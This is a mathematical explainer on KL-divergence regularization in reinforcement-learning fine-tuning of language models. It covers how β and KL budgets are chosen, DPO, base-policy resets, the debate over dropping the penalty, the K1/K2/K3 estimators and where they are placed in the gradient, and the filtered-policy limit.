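After sampling a token, the program subtracts log(π/π0) for that token from the remaining budget. If the new policy makes the token less likely than the base policy did, the logarithm is negative and the remaining budget increases. An untrained network uses a sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. Cohen and colleagues also raised the total budget gradually from zero over the first half of training, so the agent started with policies very close to the base policy.

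With this design, a high-reward strategy can't outweigh the constraint, and there is no β to tune. But the budget limits only the total KL, so the agent can use it wherever it gains the most reward. In the experiments, the agent used much of the budget early in the conversation to switch to a simple strategy that needed little additional KL to continue. The mixture also uses nats less efficiently than a tilt. Whenever α is below 1, every token keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its base probability, so the policy can't rule out a bad token completely.

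### Choosing β from a target success rate

Neither a coefficient nor a number of nats says much about the behaviour that will result. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a developer can start from the behaviour instead. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conversion. Let p be the base policy's success rate and μ the rate the developer wants. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so

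μ/(1 − μ) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(1/β).

Solving for β gives

β = 1 / ( log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[p/(1 − p)] ).

Because answers with equal rewards keep their odds, only the split between success and failure changes. The divergence is therefore the same as between two biased coins:

KL = μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − p) ).

Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time and the developer wants 90%. The odds have to go from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Since log 81 is 4.39, β is 1/4.39, or about 0.23. The divergence is 0.9 · log 9 − 0.1 · log 9 = 1.76 nats. The same target needs a very different β if the base policy is stronger or weaker:

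| Base success rate | β needed for 90% | KL from base, nats | Success rate at β = 0.2276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 98.8% |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 99.9% |

Dymetman concludes that comparing different base models at the same β confuses what the developer is asking for with how good each model already was. Some projects score failures as −1 instead of 0, which doubles the gap between the two rewards and so doubles every β in the table.

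The formula requires p, which Dymetman suggests estimating by running the checker on a batch of samples from the base policy. A moderate error in the estimate is tolerable. If the estimate is 10% and the true value is 5%, the trained policy succeeds 81% of the time instead of 90%. Variation between prompts is a bigger problem. Suppose the base policy succeeds 1% of the time on half of the prompts and 19% on the other half, which also averages 10%. With β = 0.2276, the success rates rise to 45% and 95%, for an average of only 70%. Using a separate β for each prompt would fix this but would require estimating p for each one, and no β helps with a prompt on which the base policy never succeeds.

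### Direct preference optimization

In all these schemes, the policy learns from its own samples, scored by a separate reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimal policy without sampling from the policy or training a reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a judge preferred one answer, y_w, to the other, y_l.

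The method relies on the rearranged formula for the tilted policy, in which an answer's reward is β · log( π\*(y)/π0(y) ) plus the constant β log Z. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that judges prefer y_w with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the probability of each preference in terms of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy so that the observed preferences become as likely as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of

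loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w)/π0(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π0(y_l) ) ] ).

The quantity β · log(π/π0) replaces the reward model's score and is named the implicit reward in the code that Lambert reproduces. To see what β does, suppose that judges prefer one answer to another 75% of the time. The difference in reward is then log 3, and the loss is lowest when the policy multiplies π0's odds between the two answers by 3^(1/β), which is 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

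The developer sets β, and nothing adjusts it during training. Lambert's statement that β sets the KL divergence explicitly is true of the ideal solution, but an actual run doesn't measure or limit KL(π‖π0), because it never draws samples from the new policy. The constraint can fail outright when judges prefer y_w to y_l in every comparison. The implied difference in reward is then infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the policy makes y_w more probable relative to y_l, whatever the value of β.

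The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no judge has compared. Lambert describes one remedy, which adds a term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high absolute probability.

### Moving the base policy

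The base policy doesn't have to stay fixed. Lambert notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning, and a developer can replace it repeatedly, so that training continues after the policy has gone as far as the penalty allows. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, replaced it after every round and showed what this does to the optimum. Two rounds at β = 1, as noted earlier, give the policy for β = 0.5. In general, each round at coefficient β0 that reaches its exact optimum adds r/β0 to the exponent, so after m rounds

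π_m(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp( m · r(y)/β0 ).

This is the tilted policy for a single round at β0/m.

For the base policy that succeeds 10% of the time, a β0 of 0.23 would raise the success rate to 90% in a single round. If β0 is four times as large, at 0.91, each round triples the odds of success, so four rounds raise the success rate from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. The policy moves no more than 0.15 nats from its current base policy in any round, yet it ends 1.76 nats from the original one. A fifth round would raise the success rate to 96%, and with enough rounds the original base policy places no limit on the success rate. The coefficient of such a run therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of resets.

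A gradual version replaces the base policy with a blend of the old base and the new policy. If the blend moves a fraction η of the way toward the new policy in log-probability, each round adds η/β0 to the strength of the tilt instead of 1/β0, so the policy drifts more slowly but still without limit.

Song and Zhu measured how far real training falls short of exact optimisation. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose the next of 8 safety tests or the next of 12 steps in checking a physics problem, with the reward for each choice fixed in advance. Eight rounds at β0 = 0.375 should give the tilted policy for β = 0.047. They calculated the β actually reached from the fact that, for any two tilted policies, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to the difference in 1/β times the difference in average reward. This β was about 0.14 for the first task and 0.16 for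 the second, so the resets had loosened the constraint only about a third as much as the formula predicts. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to too few training steps and samples per round. On the safety-test task, it nearly disappeared when β0 was 1.5 or more, since each round then requires a smaller change.

### The dispute over dropping the penalty

Since early 2025, many developers have removed the penalty when training models to reason. In this kind of training, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1, which made this kind of training popular, was trained using GRPO with its KL penalty, but several projects that tried to reproduce or improve on its results left the penalty out.

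*DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct argument for dropping the penalty. Training from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from the original, so the restriction serves no purpose there. A second argument is that a rule that checks the answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without the penalty, and it scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

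*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL term in the reward or the loss. Training was stable for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest outperformed DeepSeek's model on three benchmarks after a tenth of the training steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another minimal recipe. According to Dymetman, both it and *DAPO* argue that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long reasoning. *UloRL* (2025), a method for even longer outputs, follows *DAPO* in leaving out the penalty. This also saves the memory and computation needed to run the frozen model.

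These results show that a model can reach high accuracy without the penalty, but they are weaker evidence that removing it helps. Yu and colleagues report how much each of their changes added to accuracy as it rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with the full method, but they don't list removing the KL term as one of those changes. Both projects also limited individual updates in other ways. Yu and colleagues kept PPO's clipping, and Hu and colleagues made exactly one policy update per batch of fresh samples.

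The argument for keeping the penalty is that it distinguishes between policies that earn the same right-or-wrong reward. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good. A policy that has memorised one correct solution scores as well as one that still gives every correct solution the base policy could produce. If only the final answer is checked, the score also doesn't depend on whether the writing is clear or keeps to one language. With even a very small β, the correct policy closest to the base scores best. In practice, a small β may be too weak to prevent the loss of variety, for reasons discussed in a later section. Yu and colleagues saw their early runs lose variety quickly, and changed the clipping in response so that rare tokens could gain probability faster.

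The two sides agree more than they seem to. If the checker is reliable and accuracy is all that matters, Yu and colleagues' reasoning holds and the penalty mostly slows training. But if developers also care about things the checker doesn't measure, the large divergence that Yu and colleagues take for granted is a reason for more caution.

### How far policies drift without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays near the base policy to some degree by itself; if so, dropping the penalty matters less. In Lambert's summary, many different policies would solve a new task, and training on the model's own samples tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the original model. Supervised training on examples written by others tends to end further away and to forget more. When Shenfeld and colleagues varied the factors separately, using the model's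 own samples accounted for the whole difference, and also training the model to make bad answers less likely had no noticeable effect.

Stopping training early can have the same effect as a KL penalty. If a learner with no penalty raises the log-probability of each answer at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus the average reward, its policy changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − E[r]). This equation also describes how the tilted policy changes as 1/β grows. The learner therefore passes through exactly the policies that a penalty would have selected, and stopping at time t is equivalent to setting β = 1/t. Ordinary gradient steps follow this path only roughly, because they favour answers that are already common.

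The number of training steps can partly limit divergence from the base policy, as β does. Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained for about a million episodes with β = 0. Its divergence from the base policy rose at first and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably, while the reward kept rising.

But "close" in *RL's Razor* means closer than supervised training that performs equally well on the task, which is compatible with the large absolute distances that Yu and colleagues expect. The tendency to stay close also doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. If sampling from the policy can expose a flaw in the reward, the idealised learner keeps moving towards that flaw as long as training continues.

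### What recent large models use

By 2026 the penalty had largely disappeared from published recipes for training models as agents, according to Lambert's survey of technical reports. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 include neither a KL penalty nor a base policy to measure from. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

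Lambert gives two reasons for the change. Rewards from a checker are much less prone to overoptimization than those from a reward model, and agents that use tools have a more pressing problem. Their episodes often last more than 20 turns, so the policy being trained may have changed by the time an episode ends. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training was stable when episodes had fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10.

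The training methods for GLM-5 and Kimi ignore tokens whose probability differs too much between the policy that generated them and the policy being trained. This limit works like a trust region that moves with the policy.

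## How is the divergence estimated, and why does its place in the algorithm matter?

The formulas so far treat the KL divergence as a known number. For a language model, nobody can compute it exactly, because the definition sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 responses of 1,000 tokens. Training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses and uses the estimate to pull the policy back towards the base policy. Some common ways of doing this exert no pull on average, and one moves the policy further from the base policy.

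### Three estimators

The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the new policy, so the simplest way to estimate it is to sample a response, compute its log-probability under both policies and take the difference. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this estimate during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. However, the log-ratio from a single response is a poor estimate, and it is often negative even though the true divergence never is.

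Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that much later code follows, compared three estimators. With ρ = π0(y)/π(y) for a sampled output y, they are

K1 = −log ρ,

K2 = (log ρ)²/2,

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average is exactly KL(π‖π0). K3 adds ρ − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero because Σ π(y) · π0(y)/π(y) = Σ π0(y) = 1, so K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1. K2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the divergence.

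In the earlier example, the base policy gives cheerful and plain answers equally often. The table shows each estimator's average and standard deviation for a policy that has moved a little and for one that has moved further:

| Estimator | Average at 60% cheerful | Standard deviation | Average at 90% cheerful | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| K2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
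| K3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

At 60%, bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes almost 10,000 samples with K1 and fewer than 10 with K3. Schulman found a similar gap using two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.4 times for K3. When it was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for K1 and 1.7 times for K3, and K2 was off by 25%. He concluded that K3 appeared to be strictly better than K2.

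K3's advantage over K1 shrinks as the policies move apart, and it can reverse. If the policy gives cheerful answers 99% of the time, the true divergence is 0.64, and the standard deviation is 0.46 for K1 but 4.5 for K3. The policy now gives plain answers so rarely that ρ is 50 for each one, which makes K3 45. K3's variance can even be infinite, as Liu, Liu and colleagues show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025).

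More computation can also reduce the noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average where possible. The program still has to sample the text, but at each position it can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token.

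### Reward or loss

Restraining the policy requires the gradient of the divergence, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases the divergence fastest. A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient.

There are two usual places for the estimate. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, as the previous section described. GRPO adds it to the loss, the function that training software differentiates and then minimises. Let k(y) be any of the three estimators. Its average is Σ π(y) · k(y), and the product rule gives

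∇E[k] = E[ ∇k(y) ] + E[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ],

since ∇π = π · ∇log π. The direct term, E[∇k], comes from the change in the estimate for a given output. The sampling term, E[k · ∇log π], comes from the change in how often the policy produces each output.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains which term each placement keeps. An estimate in the loss contributes only the direct term, because software that differentiates a loss treats the sampled outputs as fixed. An estimate in the reward contributes only the sampling term, because a reward is a plain number that scales the change in an output's log-probability.

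For K1, the direct term is E[∇log π], because the base policy doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. This equals Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of a sum that is always 1, so it is zero. The whole gradient of the divergence is therefore the sampling term,

∇KL(π‖π0) = E[ log(π/π0) · ∇log π ].

K1 in the reward gives exactly this. K1 in the loss gives zero on average, whatever the value of β, and adds only noise.

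Differentiating K2 gives log(π/π0) · ∇log π, so K2 has the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is biased. Tang and Munos (2025) prove this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, as do Liu and colleagues.

Differentiating K3 gives (1 − ρ) · ∇log π. The 1 term averages to zero, and the −ρ term averages to −Σ π0(y) · ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π0‖π). Putting K3 in the loss therefore penalises KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0). (Papers disagree about which of the two to call "reverse".) Putting K3 in the reward gives the rest of the true gradient, ∇KL(π‖π0) − ∇KL(π0‖π), so it rewards the policy for increasing KL(π0‖π).

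A positive weight makes an answer less likely, and a negative weight makes it more likely. Equal weights cancel, so at 90% cheerful, the average pull back towards 50:50 is the difference between the two weights.

| Placement | Weight on cheerful | Weight on plain | Pull towards base | What the penalty lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward, or K2 in loss | 0.59 | −1.61 | 2.20 | KL(π‖π0) |
| K1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | nothing |
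| K3 in loss | 0.44 | −4.00 | 4.44 | KL(π0‖π) |
| K3 in reward | 0.14 | 2.39 | −2.25 | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) |

Using K3 in the reward penalizes the plain answer more, although the policy already gives it too rarely, and this pushes the policy further from the base. Using K3 in both places adds its two rows together, which gives the correct weights of 0.59 and −1.61.

### Which policy K3 in the loss aims at

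GRPO made K3 in the loss popular, so its target matters in practice. For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with a poor, a decent and an excellent answer, the tilted policy at β = 0.5 has probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. K3 in the loss aims instead at 0.22, 0.04 and 0.73, for a divergence KL(π‖π0) of 2.80 nats instead of 0.92.

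The difference is greater for behaviour that is very rare under the base policy. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy uses the one-in-a-million trick from the previous section in 2% of answers. With K3 in the loss, the optimal policy uses it in 90% of answers, at a divergence of 12.1 nats, and the share would still be 90% if the base policy used the trick once in a billion answers. The policy would have to sample the trick during training before it could learn it, but after that the penalty would do little to keep the trick rare.

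The reason is that the weight 1 − ρ can never exceed 1. If an answer has become a million times as likely as under the base policy, K1 in the reward gives it a weight of 13.8, while K3 in the loss gives it a weight just below 1. Liu and colleagues warn that this weakens the constraint late in training. If an answer has instead fallen to a thousandth of its base probability, K3 overcorrects. Its weight is −999, compared with −6.9 for K1, so a single rare sample can cause a very large update.

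Near the base policy, the two directions of the KL divergence almost agree, so the choice between them matters less. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using K3 in the loss led to similar rewards to the correct gradient at the same divergence, while using K1 in the loss led to a higher divergence for the same reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The divergence was large at the start, and the correct gradient steadily reduced it, but using K3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

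### The cost of later tokens

The derivation above treats a response as one choice, whereas most code applies the loss to each token separately. An early token also affects the text that follows and how much the policy diverges there. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the correct weight on a token is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Earlier log-ratios are left out because the token can't influence them.

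A loss applied token by token includes only each token's own log-ratio, even with K2. Suppose both policies are equally likely to open an answer with "Well", but the new policy then diverges by 5 nats over the rest of the answer. The full gradient penalizes "Well" for those 5 nats, but the token-level loss doesn't. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss did.

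### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. A program checked each final answer to determine the reward. They set the coefficient β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Each update used fresh samples, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for four other answers to the same question.

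With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust and trained stably at 0.05, but not at 1. Where training stayed stable, Qwen's accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. With K3 in the reward, both models partially or completely collapsed at every β. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, and accuracy was higher at lower β.

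Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable settings, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6.2% higher in mathematics and 19.1% higher in the sciences, in relative terms. Llama's relative gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. In a shorter test with Qwen at β = 0.1, using K1 in both the reward and the loss, or K3 in both, also beat using K3 in the loss alone. This supports the theory, since both combinations have the correct gradient.

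The evidence against K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward is strong, because theory predicts both failures and they appeared in both models. The advantage of K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss is less certain. The same β doesn't impose the same constraint in the two settings, and since accuracy fell as β rose, K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because its penalty was effectively stronger. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept KL(π0‖π) lower, but say that this doesn't directly explain the gap in scores. A comparison at equal divergence would be more informative. Tang and Munos made one and found little difference, though only at small divergences. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best.

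A penalty was more useful when the samples were out of date. Large training systems often generate answers and update the model at the same time, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how far sampling can lag behind the updates. Training was unstable with no penalty, K1 in the loss, or K3 in the reward, but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test.

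### Corrections for old samples

None of the four placements has an exactly correct gradient when the samples come from an older policy, π_old. PyTorch's documentation for one implementation of K3, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy being scored. The usual remedy is an importance weight, w = π/π_old, which corrects for the old policy choosing some tokens more often than the current policy would and others less often. PPO already multiplies the reward signal by this weight, so a penalty inside the reward is weighted too. GRPO does not apply the weight to its separate penalty, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

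Multiplying K3 by the weight inside the loss also fixes its gradient. The weight depends on the current policy, so differentiating the product gives

∇(w · K3) = w · [ K3 + (1 − ρ) ] · ∇log π = w · K1 · ∇log π.

The missing sampling term reappears, which makes the gradient correct for each token, though it still omits the divergence penalty for later tokens.

DeepSeek adopted this correction in a released model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the uncorrected K3 gave extremely large weights to tokens that had become much less likely than they were under the base policy. The resulting noisy updates degraded the model's outputs and made training unstable. DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varied by subject and mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

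Other projects have switched to K2 in the loss. Liu and colleagues note that ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, uses it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses it for models that don't generate text one token at a time, because the exponential in K3 made training unstable.

Shah and colleagues used the verl library for their main experiments. Its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes a penalty in the loss with a default coefficient of 0.001. According to the page, adding a plus sign to an estimator's name keeps the estimator's value but replaces its gradient with that of K2. From its introduction until April 2026, this option crashed at the first training step that used it. A contributor's one-line fix, which MaxwellJryao (2026) describes in *[algo] fix*, made it work.

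### A conflict with GRPO's normalisation

Putting K1 in the reward can make training collapse with some algorithms. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the penalty in the reward under GRPO, and training collapsed for Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, only the penalty makes their rewards differ, and the division cancels β. Differences of a thousandth of a point then count as much as the difference between right and wrong. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

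Yao and colleagues instead normalise the reward alone and then, at each token, subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was correct. On the 2024 AIME, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 64% with this method, 51% with K3 in the loss and 53% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with K3 in the loss (47%) than with this method (41%), so the correct gradient didn't always produce the better model.

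## What does the optimal policy become as the allowed divergence grows?

Lowering β, or raising the budget K, moves the tilted policy further from the base policy. The result depends on how the base policy's outputs are distributed over rewards. If the base policy sometimes produces an output with the highest possible reward, the tilted policy approaches a limit and its divergence levels off. If there is always a better output, the reward and the divergence keep rising together, at a rate that depends on how rare high rewards are. We assume throughout this section that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Errors in the reward change these results at large divergence, as we discuss in a later section.

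### The filtered policy

Let r_max be the highest reward among the outputs that the base policy can give, and suppose there are finitely many outputs. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula for the tilted policy by exp(−r_max/β) gives

π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp( −(r_max − r(y))/β ) / Σ_z π0(z) · exp( −(r_max − r(z))/β ).

For an output with the highest reward, the exponential is 1 whatever the value of β. For every other output it shrinks to zero as β does. The limit is therefore

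π_f(y) = π0(y)/A if r(y) = r_max, and 0 otherwise,

where A is the total probability that the base policy gives to outputs of the highest reward. This is the filtered policy. To sample from it, one can draw from the base policy until a top-scoring output appears, which takes 1/A draws on average.

Every output that the filtered policy gives is exactly 1/A times as likely as before, so the logarithm in the KL divergence is the same for all of them:

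KL(π_f‖π0) = log(1/A) = −log A.

In the earlier example with a poor, a decent and an excellent answer, A is 0.01, and the filtered policy always gives the excellent answer, with a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The tilted policy has a divergence of 4.22 nats at β = 0.2 and 4.60 nats at β = 0.1, where its average reward is 1.9996 out of 2. Its divergence never exceeds 4.61 nats, so allowing more divergence than that does not increase the reward.

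Song and Zhu show that for small β, the shortfall from the highest reward is about C · exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards and C depends on the base policy. In the example, Δ is 1 and C is 9, because the decent answer starts out nine times as common as the excellent one. The formula gives a shortfall of 0.061 at β = 0.2 (the true value is 0.065) and 0.0004 at β = 0.1. Once β is well below Δ, lowering it further barely increases the reward.

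Their trained agents moved roughly along this path. The tilt formula predicted how much each choice probability would change, using only the starting policy and a β calibrated to the progress training had actually made. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.76 for choosing safety tests and 0.89 for choosing steps in a physics problem. In one situation they examined closely, reward and variety departed from the small-β formulas in the earlier rounds, when β was too large for the formulas to apply, but followed them in the later rounds. These agents chose among a handful of predefined options, so the result shows that training can follow the ideal path in a small problem, but not that it does so for free text.

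The ceiling depends on the kind of reward. It is 2.3 nats for a checker that accepts 10% of the base policy's answers and 13.8 nats for one that accepts one answer in a million. A learned reward model gives nearly every text its own score, so there is usually a single best text. If that text has 200 tokens and the base policy gives each one a probability of one half, the ceiling is 200 · ln 2, or 139 nats, far beyond the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. Saturation therefore matters in practice for checkers, while for learned rewards the growth before the ceiling matters more.

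### How close the tilted policy gets

For rewards of 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, Dymetman proves that the tilted policy converges to the filtered policy in three senses but not in a fourth. Let μ be the tilted policy's success rate at a given β. Correct outputs have the same relative proportions under both policies, so the tilted policy gives each one μ times its filtered probability and gives the remaining 1 − μ to incorrect outputs. As β falls to zero, μ rises to 1, and the tilted policy's probabilities approach those of the filtered policy.

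The probability of each output tends to its probability under the filtered policy. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs, equals 1 − μ and tends to zero. And

KL(π_f‖π\*) = −log μ,

which also tends to zero. But KL(π\*‖π_f) is infinite for every β above zero, because the tilted policy still gives incorrect outputs occasionally and the filtered policy never does.

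Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time. At β = 0.23, the tilted policy succeeds 90% of the time, its total variation distance from π_f is 0.10, and KL(π_f‖π\*) is 0.105. At β = 0.1, it fails about once in 2,400 answers, and the distance and the KL divergence are both about 0.0004. Dymetman credits the first two kinds of convergence to earlier work by Kruszewski and colleagues and adds the third. The same limits hold for any bounded reward, provided some output reaches the maximum.

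The two policies behave similarly even though the divergence is infinite, since hardly anyone would notice one failure in 2,400. The infinite divergence does matter for choosing a training objective. A developer who wants the filtered policy might try to drop β and minimise KL(π‖π_f) directly. But an ordinary language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, including incorrect ones, so this objective is infinite for every model the developer could train and can't be used to rank them. KL(π_f‖π) is finite in the same situation, and some alternative methods minimise it instead.

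### Why the base policy's proportions survive

Ordinary reward maximisation, with β set to exactly zero, doesn't single out the filtered policy. In Dymetman's example, three of five outputs are correct, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the other two are incorrect, with 0.25 each. The filtered policy gives the correct outputs 20%, 44% and 36% of the time, but a policy that always gives the first correct output earns the same reward of 1.

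The divergences differ, however. The filtered policy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy, while always giving the first output costs ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For any policy q that gives only top-scoring outputs,

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π_f) − log A,

since π0 equals A · π_f on those outputs. The filtered policy is thus the closest of all the perfect policies to the base policy, and any positive β makes it the best of them. The formula for the tilted policy leads to the same conclusion. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds at every β, so they keep them in the limit too.

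The filtered policy's advantage becomes very small as β shrinks. In the example, the filtered policy beats the single-answer policy by 1.61 · β, which at β = 0.001 is a reward difference of 0.0016. The filtered policy always scores higher, but a small error in training can easily outweigh this margin. This is one reason trained policies often lose variety even with a penalty, the subject of the next section.

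When the budget is large enough, the filtered policy is no longer the only optimum. With a ceiling of K = 2.30 nats and no penalty below it, a policy that always gives the first output is allowed and earns the maximum reward, so it ties with the filtered policy. More generally, once K exceeds −log A, every perfect policy with KL(q‖π_f) ≤ K + log A is optimal. The extra budget can't increase the reward, but it allows the policy to drop correct answers that the base policy would have given. The penalty form differs from the budget form here because even a tiny penalty gives a unique solution.

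Filtering preserves the relative probabilities of complete correct answers, but not necessarily those of the steps that lead to them. Suppose the base policy starts half of its proofs with algebra and half with geometry, and 20% of the algebraic proofs but only 5% of the geometric ones are correct. The filtered policy then starts with algebra 80% of the time. It favours the opening from which the base policy succeeds more often, even though a perfect policy could succeed with either.

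### Problems with many steps

For longer problems, Zhang bounds how much is lost by keeping a penalty. Let H be the number of steps and p_min the smallest probability that the base policy gives to any available action. Then the best penalised score lies below the highest achievable reward by at most

β · H · log(1/p_min).

This bound holds because the policy that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward diverges from the base policy by at most log(1/p_min) at each step. Its penalised score therefore falls short of the highest expected reward by no more than the bound, and the optimal penalised score is at least as high. In the earlier example of cautious and bold openings, there are at most two steps and every choice has a base probability of one half, so the bound at β = 0.5 is 0.69. The highest reward is 2 and the best penalised score is 1.43, so the actual shortfall is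 0.57.

For a language model this bound is very loose, because some tokens have very small probabilities. The filtered policy gives a tighter bound, because its reward is r_max and its KL penalty is β · log(1/A). If a checker accepts 10% of the base policy's answers (A = 0.1), the shortfall is at most 2.3β, regardless of answer length.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the optimal values converge in a general setting that includes continuous actions, such as the force applied by a robot's motor, but leaves open whether the optimal policies also converge. One difficulty is that a single best action may have probability zero under a continuous base policy. In that case, there is no filtered policy to converge to, and the divergence has no upper bound.

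### When there is always a better output

Even a bounded reward can lead to unlimited divergence if no output reaches the bound. Suppose the base policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For small β, the tilted policy's average shortfall from 1 is about β, and its divergence K is about log(1/β) − 1 nats. The shortfall is therefore about exp(−(K + 1)), which is 0.018 at 3 nats and 0.0009 at 6, so further divergence soon adds little reward.

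Rewards with no upper limit behave differently. Suppose that under the base policy they follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies the density at reward r by exp(r/β):

exp( −(r − m)²/(2σ²) ) · exp(r/β).

Completing the square shows that this is another normal curve, with the same width and its centre moved to m + σ²/β. The gain in average reward is therefore σ²/β. Outputs with equal rewards keep their odds, so the divergence between the two policies is the same as that between the two reward distributions, and for normal distributions of equal width it is the squared shift divided by 2σ²:

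K = σ²/(2β²).

Solving for β gives σ/√(2K), and so

gain = σ²/β = σ√(2K).

A divergence of half a nat allows a gain of one standard deviation, 2 nats allows two, and 8 nats allows four. Doubling the gain always requires four times the divergence. At 10 nats, the average output is 4.5 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, a level that the base policy exceeds about once in 260,000 attempts.

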